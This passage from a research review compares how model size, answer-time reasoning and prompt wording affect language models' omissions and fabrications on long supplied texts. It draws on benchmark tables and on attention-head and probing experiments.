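Grounding error fell with each increase in model size, but fabrication fell less consistently. Between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, grounding error fell by two-thirds and fabrication by only about a sixth. The 70-billion-parameter Llama fabricated more often than the 8-billion one, even though it was much better at finding facts. The results for these two families fit the idea that increasing model size reduces failures to find the answer more than it reduces fabrication.

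Qwen3 fits this pattern less well. Its grounding error hardly changed from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, while its fabrication rate fell from 57% to 22%. From 14 billion to 32 billion, its grounding error nearly halved and its fabrication rate hardly changed.

Training can matter as much as size. A later release of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a grounding error of 11.8% and a fabrication rate of 25.9%. It fabricated less than half as often as the original release, and slightly less often than the original 8-billion-parameter model. Roig likewise concludes that resistance to fabrication comes largely from training.

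### Size and length together

Lewis's tests of the newer Qwen3.5 family come close to varying model size and distractor load together while scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately. The table shows results for the models without extra reasoning, with the active parameter count in brackets for mixture-of-experts models.

| Parameters | Grounding error, 32K | Grounding error, 200K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 200K |
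|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 28.5% | 46.2% | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| 4B | 4.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% | 29.1% |
| 9B | 4.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 27B | 1.6% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| 35B (3B) | 1.5% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| 122B (10B) | 2.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 397B (17B) | 0.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

In this family, larger models made both errors less often. At 32,000 tokens, the largest model's rate for each error was between a fifth and a quarter of the 4-billion-parameter model's. At 200,000 tokens, its grounding error was about a third of the smaller model's, and its fabrication rate was about an eighth. At this length, the larger model's advantage was greater in avoiding fabrication than in finding facts, the reverse of the Qwen 2.5 pattern.

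Error rates also rose less with document length in the larger models. When length increased from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, each of the 4-billion-parameter model's error rates rose by about 10 points. The largest model's grounding error rate rose by about 4 points, and its fabrication rate did not rise.

These figures are strong evidence against a general rule that increasing model size reduces omissions but not inventions. They do not show that extra parameters alone reduce fabrication, because Qwen's developers may have trained the sizes differently. Since grounding error includes intrusions, the largest model's remaining 5% could be mostly omissions, mostly wrong values or a mixture.

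A newer model of the same size can make one error less often and the other more often. With reasoning on and 32,000 tokens of text, Qwen3.5-27B had a grounding error of 4.8% and a fabrication rate of 8.2%. Its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, had a grounding error of 0.3%, the lowest of any model Lewis tested, so it would have ranked first on a test with only answerable questions. But it fabricated answers to 28.4% of the unanswerable questions.

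### Recent frontier models

RIKER covers few of the leading commercial models. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested more of them, with inputs of up to a million tokens. The inputs are transcripts about companies' results, published after the models' training data ended. Each of the 204 items is a claim about a figure that one company's transcript never mentions, such as the carbon emissions of the software company DocuSign, so the only correct response is "not mentioned". Other companies' transcripts in the same input often discuss similar figures, which makes them hard distractors.

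| Model | Tokens of text | Failed to answer "not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 250,000 | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 27.0% |

The developers don't publish these models' sizes, but mini, Flash and Sonnet are their smaller, cheaper lines. In each pair, the smaller model failed more often. GPT-5.4-mini did worst, even with only a quarter as much text as GPT-5.5. The models in each pair also differ in version, so size may not account for the whole gap. Still, like those for Qwen3.5, these results suggest that a larger model can be much better at recognizing that something is missing.

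HALC-Bench has no answerable questions, so a high score may only show that a model readily declines to answer. Dilmegani also tested Claude Fable 5, which scored 100%, but it used tools to search the text as a file instead of reading all of it in its context window. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with those of models that read the full text.

The scoring may also overstate how often models invent facts. Dilmegani treats a "no" response to a claim as evidence that the model thinks it saw a different figure, but for some models a "no" may indicate only that the transcript doesn't support the claim. This could partly explain why GPT-5.4-mini failed on two-thirds of the HALC-Bench items but fabricated on only 17% of RIKER's unanswerable questions at 200,000 tokens. The amount of text was similar, so the kind of question evidently matters a great deal.

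### Reasoning before answering

In Lewis's test, extra reasoning at answer time often affected fabrication more than it affected grounding error. The figures below are for 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Grounding error, reasoning off | Grounding error, reasoning on | Fabrication, reasoning off | Fabrication, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 7.5% | 5.4% | 69.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium when on) | 1.6% | 2.9% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
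| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.0% | 4.9% | 18.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.9% | 0.3% | 14.4% | 28.4% |

Lewis tested seven Qwen3.5 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced fabrication in all of them and slightly raised grounding error in the five smallest. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly. Greater caution would produce this pattern, although small increases in grounding error could have other causes. Caution can't be the main explanation for Nemotron, where reasoning reduced both errors. Qwen3.6-27B showed the opposite pattern, with less grounding error but twice as many fabrications.

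With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-4B fabricated answers to 5.1% of unanswerable questions, less than half the rate of Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off. Comparisons of models by size therefore have to hold the reasoning setting constant.

### Telling a model not to invent

A user can't retrain a model but can change its instructions. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured how such changes affect omission and hallucination. They inserted invented facts about the characters into the novels of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models a 30-question quiz. The questions tested whether a model could find a stated fact ("extraction"), draw an inference, and avoid inventing an answer when the text had none ("faithfulness"). The researchers put the facts together in one paragraph and tested it at ten positions in each of ten text lengths.

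Both versions of the prompt told the model to infer the most logical answer from the story if the story didn't state one. The stricter version also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the results at each model's maximum length.

| Model | Tokens of text | Extraction, standard prompt | Extraction, strict prompt | Faithfulness, standard prompt | Faithfulness, strict prompt |
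|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

The strict prompt changed ChatGPT-5-mini's behavior considerably but barely affected the other three models. ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score fell by 17 points and its faithfulness score rose by 17. If all of its failed extractions were omissions, its sensitivity under the signal detection formulas was 1.84 with the standard prompt and 1.86 with the strict one, so the instruction made it less willing to answer but no better at detecting whether the answer was present.

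Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the lost correct answers a "safety tax". Part of the loss may come from how the two prompts differ. The strict prompt forbids invention but also gives the model wording for declining to answer, which the standard prompt lacks. Testing a prompt with the same wording but no prohibition would show whether the wording or the prohibition mattered.

Length alone had a different effect on ChatGPT-5-mini, lowering its extraction but barely changing its faithfulness. With the standard prompt, extraction averaged 96% over all lengths and fell to 89% at the maximum, while faithfulness went from 74% to 73%. With the strict prompt, extraction fell from 90% to 72% and faithfulness stayed at 90%. The surrounding novels contained few lookalikes for the inserted facts, so this fits dilution's prediction that unrelated text mainly causes omissions.

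The 100 questions per cell are weaker evidence than 100 independent questions would be, because the facts were in one paragraph and a model that overlooked it could miss all ten extraction questions at once. ChatGPT-5-mini's 17-point loss could therefore come from two of the ten positions. The models are also the small, inexpensive ones of late 2025, so the table provides little evidence about how current frontier models respond to the same instruction.

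A second experiment scattered the facts through the text according to nine statistical distributions, with one quiz for each distribution and prompt. ChatGPT-5-mini answered all ten extraction questions correctly when the facts were mostly near the two ends, and none when they were clustered tightly around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a p-value of about 0.00001 for this difference and conclude that it proves a structural weakness.

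The test can't support that conclusion because it treats ten answers from a single response as independent trials and compares one of the best of the nine results with the worst. In the failed quiz, the model also got every inference question wrong and every faithfulness question right, as it would if it had denied everything it was asked. One such response would produce all ten extraction failures. With the strict prompt, three of the nine quizzes had this pattern.

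Ebrahimzadeh and Salili recognize the danger of scoring such a response on faithfulness alone, since it would earn 100%. On average across the nine quizzes, the strict prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness from 70% to 91% but lowered its extraction from 72% to 49%.

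## Comparisons of smaller and larger models

Developers often release families of models that differ mainly in size. Comparing models within a family comes closest to isolating the effect of size, although developers may also train each model differently. Four studies from 2026 make such comparisons. None counts omissions and hallucinations separately on a supplied text, and two supply no text, so each provides evidence on only part of the question.

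### The pull of words in the prompt

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, used logits to measure how strongly a word in the prompt attracts a model. They took an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and placed a short text containing a wrong answer in front of it. The pull of the wrong word, which they call "contextual entrainment", is the change in its logit:

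pull = logit with the added text − logit without it

A pull of 1 multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7, compared with a word whose logit has not changed. The researchers measured the pull in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted a power law,

pull = a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. A negative b means that the pull weakens as models grow. In the table, the "lead" is the right answer's logit minus the wrong word's, with the added text in place.

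| Added text | Pull, 111M | Pull, 13B | b | Lead, 111M | Lead, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich") | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related fact ("The capital of France is Paris") | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Unrelated fact ("Dolphins are mammals") | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word ("Telescope") | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

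By these exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the pull of false claims by about 0.47 and the pull of random words by 1.65. Six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, gave exponents with the same signs (−0.26, −0.09, +0.08 and +0.16, in the table's order). The power law may not hold for much larger models. In Cerebras-GPT, the pull of false claims had already fallen to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters and was hardly lower at 13 billion.

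Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. A random word gains more from appearing in a larger model's prompt, but the larger model is still less likely to output that word because it starts with a much stronger preference for the right answer. With the random word in the prompt, the right answer's lead over that word is 5.54 in the smaller model, which gives odds of about 255 to 1, and 8.24 in the larger model, which gives about 3,800 to 1. The lead also grew with size in Pythia for all four kinds of text.

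The related facts most resemble hard distractors in a real document, and larger models clearly handled them better. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model preferred "Paris" to "Berlin" on average, while the largest strongly preferred "Berlin". This is evidence that larger models make fewer intrusions, at least with a single short distractor.

The results for false claims are harder to interpret. If a document names the wrong capital for Germany and a user asks which capital it names, answering "Berlin" from memory is a hallucination, but this study counts it as resistance to misinformation. The study provides no evidence on omissions because it compares the scores of two words, so the model cannot abstain.

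### Robustness that levels off

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested longer distractors, most of them over 12,000 tokens. Models received problems from eleven existing tests, either alone or after a random document, an unrelated chat history or a hard distractor that resembled the problem.

In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally lost less accuracy when distractors were present. The biggest improvement was between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and there was almost none between 14 billion and 32 billion. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of distractor.

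The main results use the harmonic mean, which may exaggerate the weakness of small models because a single very low score can pull it down. By that measure, hard distractors cut the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 81%, largely because its score on one customer-service test fell to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, the drop is 45%.

Only three of the eleven tests require a model to find answers in retrieved documents, and on one of them, MultihopRAG, size was a poor predictor of accuracy across model families. Hard distractors lowered accuracy from 76% to 29% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 65% to 28% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84% to 33%, but gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77% to 72%. Settings may also affect the results, since what appears to be the same 30-billion-parameter model starts at 61% with hard distractors in the paper's training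 experiments.

Lee and colleagues report only accuracy, which plateaus between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The mix of errors could still change over that range, because a larger model could abstain less often but pick up more wrong values and have the same accuracy as a smaller one.

### Facts stored but not recalled

A model answering from memory may fail because it never stored the fact or because it cannot retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these causes for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the four were reversed, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.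 The model answered each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be right.

The share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Facts that were stored but not recalled made up a growing share of the errors, peaking at 33% when the models could reason before answering and 40% when they could not.

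This growth does not mean that larger models are worse at recall, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored. The smallest model had stored only about 15% of the facts, so it could not have failed to recall more than that, while the largest had stored 77%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stronger models from other families, did better. They had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, and with reasoning they failed to recall only 11% to 12%.

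In this study, when a model had stored a fact but could not retrieve it, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than omitting the fact. Fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unverifiable or not attempted. The study therefore identifies the causes of errors but provides little evidence about whether models omit facts or invent them.

These results apply only partly to facts in a prompt. A fact in the prompt is always available, so the model can't get it wrong for lack of having stored it. Better storage, the main benefit of size in Gemma3, would not help a model read a lease or a clinic log. Size should therefore help less with supplied text than with questions answered from memory.

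However, retrieving a fact from the prompt differs from recalling one from the weights. Many of the recall failures came from how models had learned the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, without reasoning, recalled 85% of its stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages but only 63% of those from the least visited. Retrieving a fact from the prompt doesn't depend on how often that fact appeared in training. In the RIKER results, grounding error also fell with size in several model families, so larger models can be better at retrieving supplied facts even if they are not much better at recalling stored ones.

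### When the right answer was a strong candidate

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked models 3,000 short factual questions without any accompanying text. For each question, they added up the probabilities, just before the model answered, of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if this total was at least 0.2.

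Such failures can occur because the models always output the single most probable token. In one example, the right answer was St. Basil's Cathedral, and its possible first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of 0.50. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", at 0.31, so the model gave the wrong answer.

Across nine models fine-tuned to follow instructions, commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of hallucinations, and the share rose with model size in both families. The last column below, calculated here from the study's counts, gives the share of wrong answers among questions where the right answer was a strong candidate.

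| Model | Hallucinations | Commitment failures | Share of hallucinations | Wrong when the right answer was a strong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 37% |

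The calculation assumes that the right answer was a strong candidate whenever the model answered correctly. For Qwen3.5-9B, this held for 840 of the 883 correct answers, so the true percentages are probably a little higher.

In Llama, the number of commitment failures rose from 401 to 780 with model size, while other hallucinations fell from 2,158 to 879. Both changes increased commitment failures' share of all hallucinations. But the right answer was a strong candidate far more often in the larger models, and when it was, they were wrong less often. The paper's statement that larger models "misfire more often on what they know" is therefore true as a proportion of all questions, but not of the questions where the right answer was a strong candidate.

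Most commitment failures are also weak evidence that the model knew the answer. In about 80% of them, the model began with an acceptable first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" might have come entirely from "Adam Levine". In the other 20%, the first token was already wrong, so the evidence is clearer. Among Llama models, these cases rose from 8.8% of hallucinations at 8 billion parameters to 10.2% at 70 billion, although their number fell from 178 to 170.

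Yeom and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models with base models, which lack this tuning. In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models of similar sizes, it stayed near 0.30. Size alone does not explain why larger instruction-tuned models were more confident when they made this kind of error.

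### Reasoning at answer time

Letting a model reason for longer is another way to scale it, and may not have the same effects as adding parameters. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied both in *AbstentionBench*. They collected 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some of these have a false premise or no known answer, while others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.

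Among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have. But in RIKER, the 405-billion-parameter model fabricated less than the smallest one. The questions may account for this difference, since checking whether a lease contains a clause is simpler than noticing that a question leaves out an animal's weight. The scoring also adds noise, because the model that judged whether a response was an abstention was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample.

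To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions. Giving one of them, s1.1, more tokens for reasoning, within a range of 512 to 4,096, raised its accuracy on answerable questions. Its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer, so at least some of these errors seem to come from a low threshold for answering rather than a failure to notice the problem.

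Later evidence is more mixed and no longer supports a general rule that reasoning makes models less willing to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models and finds that they tend to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while writing at least as much reasoning. In Lewis's RIKER tests, however, reasoning reduced fabrication in several newer models.

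Reasoning may help with retrieval more reliably. In Calderon and colleagues' study, it helped models designed for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard distractors present, the longer answers were less accurate for every model and test they examined. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the errors. A model may write more because it has already confused a distractor with the answer.

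### Why size might affect the errors unequally

Larger models sometimes omit much less than smaller ones but fabricate nearly as often, and this has at least four possible explanations. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Omissions as size grows | Fabrications as size grows | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination with an unchanged threshold | Fall | Stay level | Larger models have a higher d', and raising their threshold would reduce fabrications at a smaller cost in omissions. |
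| Post-training that rewards answering | Fall | Stay level or rise | The imbalance is weaker in base models, and a new release of the same size can reverse it. |
| Differences between families | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | An imbalance that appears when families are pooled disappears within each family. |
| Ceiling effects | Stop falling once they are rare | Stop falling once they are rare | Harder questions bring back the effect of size. |

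**Better discrimination.** The signal detection example showed how stronger evidence for right answers could reduce omissions while fabrications stayed at 16%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests this idea most directly, though it concerns decisions about using tools, such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the threshold for saying yes. Most of the models were too reluctant to say yes, so their main error was wrongly saying no, which is the opposite of fabrication.

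Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied answering and abstaining directly. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, two of which supply a text. They measured how well each model separates the two kinds of question by comparing its preference for answering over abstaining on answerable questions with the same preference on unanswerable ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

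| Family | Parameters | Separation | Right decisions to answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B to 12B | 0.72 to 0.85 | 64% to 77% |
| Llama 3 | 3B to 8B | 0.69 to 0.78 | 62% to 65% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B to 14B | 0.79 to 0.85 | 71% to 75% |
| Phi-4 | 4B to 14B | 0.78 to 0.83 | 71% to 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B to 9B | 0.73 to 0.80 | 66% to 70% |

The larger model separated the questions better in every family. In Llama and Phi, the better separation led to few additional correct decisions, which is what would happen if the threshold were in the wrong place.

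Treating every grounding error as an omission allows a rough check against RIKER's figures. From the 14- to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, d' rises from 1.6 to 2.4 and the threshold only from 0.65 to 0.79 standard deviations above the "absent" mean, which is close to the predicted pattern. From the 4- to the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, d' rises from 2.6 to 4.2 and the threshold from 0.9 to 1.8. An unchanged threshold can't explain the results for this newer family, but less noisy evidence, greater caution or both could.

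**Post-training.** After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers post-train a model with instruction tuning and often with rewards for correct answers. This can change the threshold without changing the model's size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had published from successive stages of post-training. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made it worse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports that two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral. It also reports that retraining four models, including the earlier Mistral release, to act more readily did not significantly change their sensitivity.

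The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models in Yeom and colleagues' study also fits this explanation, but it concerns confidence in wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. A stronger test would measure omissions and fabrications before and after post-training in models of several sizes.

Even a well-measured threshold applies only to the prompt used to measure it. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Telling them that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion by an average of 1.19, while d' changed by 0.14. Two sizes of a model could therefore seem to differ in caution because they respond differently to the same instruction.

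**Differences between families.** In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the reference 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. If a small model from one family is compared with a large model from the other, readers could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size. *AgentAbstain* similarly finds that models from the same developer tend to have similar thresholds for abstaining, with Google's models leaning toward acting and Anthropic's close to neutral. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), on models that answer questions about what they see, reports that larger models abstained better within a family but not consistently across families.

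Even within one model family, larger models don't always hallucinate less. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Qwen3 models generally abstained better as they grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated substantially more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also hallucinated substantially more on this test, and it fabricated more than the 8-billion-parameter model in RIKER. Differences in how developers trained each size might explain these reversals, which neither a steady improvement in discrimination nor a fixed tendency in each family would predict.

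An error that is already rare can fall by only a few percentage points. In RIKER's shortest texts, the largest Qwen3.5 model's fabrication rate was 15 percentage points lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's, while its grounding error rate was only 3 points lower. Relative to the smaller model's rates, both errors fell by about four-fifths. A claim that size reduces one error more than the other therefore has to specify whether the reduction is absolute or relative, and it is more convincing if it holds for both.

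Lee and colleagues found little gain beyond 14 billion parameters. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain this, because even Gemini-2.5-Pro scored only 33% on MultihopRAG with hard distractors, so larger models had plenty of room to improve.

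## Measurements inside the models

When a model wrongly replies that a log has no discharge reading, it may have failed to find the reading, or found it but failed to use it. The reply is the same in both cases. With an open model, researchers can look for the difference by measuring which parts of the text receive attention, training a simple classifier (a probe) to read information from the model's internal activations, or changing the activations to see how the answer changes. Most of this work uses small models and artificial texts.

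### Matching letters

Gong used the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. A model is given a series of 24 letters and must label each one by whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test on the letters r, t, r, the last r is a match. In r, k, t, r it is not, because the earlier r is three places back. A letter that repeats at the wrong distance is a lure. A miss, where the model labels a true match as a non-match, is this task's closest equivalent to an omission. A false alarm on a lure is more like an intrusion, since the letter did appear but in the wrong place.

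The study covers 15 models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Their median d' fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches. Size helped proportionally less with lures. In the Pythia family, the false-alarm rate for other non-matches fell from 12% in the smallest model to 3% in the largest, while the rate for lures fell from 83% to 64%.

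These errors have two possible explanations. Attention may be too imprecise, so some of the target's weight goes to its neighbors (a form of dilution). Or attention may reach the right letter, but the content of other letters interferes with the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already argued for interference, because models store several items in overlapping form. Gong tested both explanations on the trials where models made errors.

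For each model, he examined the five attention heads that mattered most to the task and counted them as on target if the target's line received at least as much attention as either neighboring line. The heads were off target in a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In 41% to 57% of misses, they were on target but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it. In 91% to 96% of lure false alarms, however, a neighboring line received more attention than the target's line.

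One process could produce both patterns, even though this contrast looks like evidence of two causes. The heads seem to attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which is the target's line on a true match and usually the lure's line on a lure trial. In both cases the heads find the earlier letter, and the error comes from how the model uses that result.

The models also had the information they needed to reject the lures. Given a random match and a random lure, a probe ranked the match higher almost every time (a median of 100% at N = 2 and 98% at N = 3), while the models themselves preferred it only 63% and 58% of the time. The probe also identified most of the lures that the models had accepted. These results do not show that any later part of the model could use the information.

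The finding about misses is weakest for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its top heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Those heads also matter less, since disabling the top ten lowered the model's d' by a median of only 0.21, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models. Other heads may have found the target, or the largest model may fail differently from most of the other models.

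### Sharper attention or less interference

Gong then changed the models' activations to see which changes improved d'. To sharpen attention, he divided the scores of the top three heads by 0.67 before the softmax. In the earlier clinic log example, this would raise the discharge reading's weight from 0.71 to 0.87. To reduce interference, he found the directions in the activations that encode which letter an item is, and removed half of the component along those directions from every earlier letter except the target.

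| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove an equal number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target letter's identity | −1.54 |
| Disable the top ten heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

The figures for flattening and for removing the target's identity cover N = 2 and 3, and the others also cover N = 4.

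Removing the other letters' identity helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, it cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while hits rose from 81% to 83%. Gong reset the answering threshold after each change, so the large drop in false alarms and small rise in hits partly reflect where the new threshold fell. With a different threshold, the same gain in d' could have reduced misses instead. The method can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing in advance which letter is the target.

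Larger models gained more from it. In Qwen2.5-14B, d' at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided 2.42 at N = 2. Increasing model size to 14 billion parameters had therefore not removed the interference.

Sharpening should have helped more if imprecise attention were the main problem. Gong's explanation is that many heads in many layers mix in the content of other letters, so sharpening a few heads removes only a small part of it. But even when every head was changed at once, sharpening gave the best result in only 2 of 30 cases, and flattening in 19.

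Attention limits a transformer with only one layer, which cannot compare two letters directly. When Gong trained such a model from scratch, its d' fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With a second layer and a suitable way of encoding position, d' stayed above 6 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that solved their memory tasks perfectly. Since the basic design can do the task, the weakness of much deeper pretrained models must come from what they learned.

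### From letters to documents

A letter-matching task cannot measure fabrication, because the only possible answers are "match" and "no match", and neither is equivalent to replying that the text does not contain the answer. The target is also at most six letters back, so the task cannot test what happens when thousands of tokens of irrelevant text compete for attention. A miss also differs from an ordinary omission, because the model has to compare two letters rather than report a value.

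Some N-back errors may also come from misunderstanding the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) attributes part of the gap between stronger and weaker models to such misunderstanding. Gong checked whether his models were following a different rule, such as 1-back instead of 2-back. A different rule best described their answers in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

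Some models also misread real documents after finding the right page. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests questions about charts and other visual evidence in long documents. Even when a search had retrieved every page with the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26 and 20 points lower than when they received only those pages. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points. A correct citation is only indirect evidence of what happened inside the model.

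### Attention in longer texts

Experiments with longer texts provide further support for dilution. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and measured the attention it received from the eight attention heads best at finding it. Across 126,473 trials on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while the logarithm of text length explained only 2% to 8%.

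Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was irrelevant, neutral filler. When statements of the same form as the target replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

However, most of that loss came from statements that gave the river a second code. Nothing in the text indicated which code was right, and Ghaffari and colleagues' test with identical decoys had the same flaw. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in the small remaining losses. The main correlation may therefore mostly reflect attention splitting between equally good candidates. Liu did not change the attention, so the study can't establish that low attention caused the errors. Liu expects methods that sharpen attention to help, but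 Gong's results give some reason to doubt this.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified "retrieval heads", the 3% to 6% of attention heads that copy words from the text into the answer, and produced both omissions and hallucinations by disabling them. The models had to find a sentence hidden in a long text, which recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. With the strongest heads disabled, models began to leave out part of the sentence, such as the park. As more heads were disabled, they increasingly invented other activities, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The same fault can therefore cause omissions when it is mild and hallucinations when it is severe.

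Wu and colleagues also looked at errors that occurred with no heads disabled. When a model gave information from the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on that passage. When it invented something, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. These patterns help distinguish intrusions from inventions, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred. Disabling heads is also a cruder change than adding distractors.

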